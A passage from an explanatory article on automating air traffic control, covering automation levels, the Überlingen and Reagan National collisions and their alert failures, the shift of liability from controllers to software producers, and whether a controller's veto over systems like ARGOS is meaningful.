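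| 2 | Director | Software proposes the best solution, and the controller can improve it and has the final say | Across Europe by 2035 |
| 3 | Supervisor | The controller chooses which flights or tasks the software handles, and can override it | None given |
| 4 | Safeguarder | Software works on its own within set limits, under a person's supervision | Some phases of flight by 2045 |

Under the plan, Europe is still meant to be at level 0 in 2030, with machine learning gradually being introduced into supporting tasks. It then has five years to reach level 2. That looks ambitious, since JARVIS, one of the projects closest to that level, was aiming only for laboratory validation in 2026.

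The Delft trial, in which controllers chose which flights to delegate, was at level 3. ARGOS on a quiet night would be close to level 4, where the software is supposed to detect when it is nearing its limits and suggest returning to a lower level.

EASA has its own scale for AI, which runs from 0 to 3, but its levels don't match the Master Plan's. At EASA's level 2, the AI can make decisions and act on them under human oversight, whereas at the Master Plan's level 2 the controller still makes the final decision. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between EASA's levels 2 and 3.

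### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided at night over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Zurich's area control centre was responsible for both aircraft. One controller was handling all the traffic at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode and switched off the main telephone system.

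Zurich's short-term conflict alert had a visual and an audible form. The visual alert did not work in the reduced mode, and the controller didn't know this. According to the BFU, it would otherwise have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for a simple instruction to keep the aircraft apart.

The audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the control room heard it. The controller had already told the Tupolev to descend, so the alert would only have shown how urgent the situation was. It sounded once, when two aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other, so the warning time depended on how fast they were closing. At 100 knots, they would have had nearly four minutes before they met, but these two were closing at about 730 knots. They had already lost separation when the alert sounded, because the reduced mode required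 7 miles.

Another alert, at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe, worked properly about two minutes before the collision. Controllers there telephoned Zurich 11 times but could not get through. The rules did not allow them to act outside their own area without first coordinating with the responsible controller, so they did not try to warn the crews on the emergency frequency.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS did not yet send its instructions to the ground, and the controller missed the Boeing crew's report because another aircraft was calling at the same time. The controller believed the problem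 was solved and turned to other traffic.

The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, they would almost certainly have avoided it too. The BFU listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS among the causes. ICAO's rule against interfering with a TCAS manoeuvre did not help, because it applied only after the pilot reported the manoeuvre, and the controller did not hear the report.

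### Washington, 29 January 2025

The conflict alert in the tower at Reagan National Airport appeared 26 seconds before the army helicopter and the airliner collided, when they were 1.6 miles apart, according to the NTSB (2026). The tower controller was talking to another helicopter and responded about six seconds later by asking the army crew whether they had the airliner in sight. The controller then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the army helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that".

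The army crew had earlier said they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it, and the controller had approved this. Homendy explains that controllers used this arrangement so often and so successfully that they found it harder to notice when it was failing. The effect resembles the complacency that reliable automation can cause. The controller was also handling helicopters and airliners together, with 12 aircraft on frequency.

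Scientific American reported that the controllers tried to notify both aircraft, but the NTSB found that the controller never warned the airliner's crew about the helicopter. The handbook called for a safety alert that gave the other aircraft's position and, if possible, told the crew to turn, climb or descend immediately. Homendy writes that such an alert to either crew could have prevented the collision, but that the question the controller asked took less thought under pressure. A tool that proposed a turn, as NASA designed TSAFE to do, might have helped, although it would have had only seconds to find one for aircraft so close to the ground. TCAS was no substitute, because it does not tell crews to manoeuvre at such low heights.

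The controller also had little reason to treat this alert as exceptional. The NTSB counted five separate conflict alerts in the 18 minutes before the collision. The system uses three methods to find conflicts, some based on where the aircraft are and others on where they are going, but the alert looks and sounds the same whichever method triggers it and however serious the conflict is.

Homendy cites a study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, which estimated that 81 to 87% of 607 conflict alerts at 22 American facilities were nuisance alerts. The British controller remembered the alert as right 98% of the time, but the two figures come from different countries and may measure different things. An alert can be right about the aircraft's paths and still be a nuisance because the controller has already dealt with the conflict. In the American study, when controllers took action, they had usually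 done so before the alert.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts show how serious each conflict is, for example with different colours or sounds. This would help controllers pick out the dangerous conflicts but would not give them more time.

### From negligence to a defective product

When a controller chooses a clearance and an accident follows, a court can ask whether the controller took reasonable care. In an early working paper on automation, Contissa noted that liability in air traffic management fell mainly on operators such as controllers and pilots. If ARGOS chooses and sends the clearance, no controller has made a choice for the court to examine.

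Maastricht commissioned a legal study of ARGOS from outside experts. Hendrickx reports that the study found a shift in liability from operators to organisations and producers, and in its grounds from negligence to defectiveness. In a claim over a defective product, the victims have to show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect and that this caused the harm, but they generally don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A producer whose software had fewer accidents than human controllers could still lose such a case if a defect caused the accident in question.

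The study used SESAR's "legal case" method. *The Legal Case* (Contissa, Sartor and colleagues, 2013) describes a legal analyst who works with the project team as it develops a new technology. The analyst can also use the method on a system already in service or after an accident, but it is more valuable during development, when the team can still change the technology's design or its instructions for use.

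In 2010 a Barcelona court decided a product liability claim over TCAS arising from the Überlingen collision. It found two alleged software defects unproven, but ruled that the pilot's guide was defective because it did not make clear that TCAS took priority over conflicting orders from controllers. The court awarded about $10.5 million for the deaths of 30 people. According to the BFU, the guide did include an instruction to follow TCAS when it contradicted a clearance, but it also described the system as a backup to air traffic control.

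If a tool needs a controller's approval and the controller approves a bad advisory, the victims may blame both the controller who accepted it and the producer whose software suggested it. Producers and providers therefore have a legal reason to keep requiring a person's approval, even if that person has little chance of catching the error.

### Whether a veto means anything

Controllers can handle situations that neither an agent's training nor hand-written rules covered. Controllers who make the decisions also know the traffic well enough to carry on when the software fails, while those who have only been supervising may not. Leaving decisions to controllers also helps with accountability, because an investigator can ask them to explain a decision and the provider can use the answer to improve training.

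These arguments depend on the person really deciding. At Ames, participants in the heaviest traffic rarely overrode the algorithm, possibly because they had no time to check its solutions. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to notice abnormal events, depending on the event. Controllers will notice an advisory sooner because it alerts them, but they may not notice as quickly that it is wrong. If a flaw takes a minute to spot, the 30 seconds that AWARE initially allows for a response would not be enough.

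The default when the controller does nothing also matters. A distracted controller can hold up a good solution until it is too late if the software waits for approval, or let a bad one through if the software acts unless the controller objects. Waiting is the better default for a short cut, because a delay only wastes fuel. It is the worse default when two aircraft are about to collide, which is why TCAS does not require the controller's approval.

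More time makes a veto more useful if the person also has information the software lacks. SMART's reviewers have the time but may have no independent forecast to check the software against. A tactical controller with five minutes' warning can look at the radar, ask the pilot about the rate of climb and choose another solution.

EASA accepts much of this criticism. It told Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role, with training, suitable alerts and the means to override the system and recover from failures. It suggests that authorities ask whether this role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible if advanced automation makes the decision.

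IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, has long held that automation must leave controllers in control of the task and that their legal responsibilities must be clear. The American union objected to being left out of SMART's design and testing, whereas Maastricht's controllers were involved in ARGOS from the start. Hendrickx describes them as willing to leave routine work to the machine so they can concentrate on difficult traffic. That is their employer's account, but the Delft trial gives it some support, since all six controllers there delegated most of the flight time.

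Providers differ in how they want to divide the work between people and software. The FAA excludes SMART from separation, and NATS now describes Bluebird's agents as possible advisers. Maastricht wants ARGOS to control some flights without a person approving each clearance. People would instead decide in advance which flights and hours to hand over, and they would have far more time to decide this than to veto each clearance.
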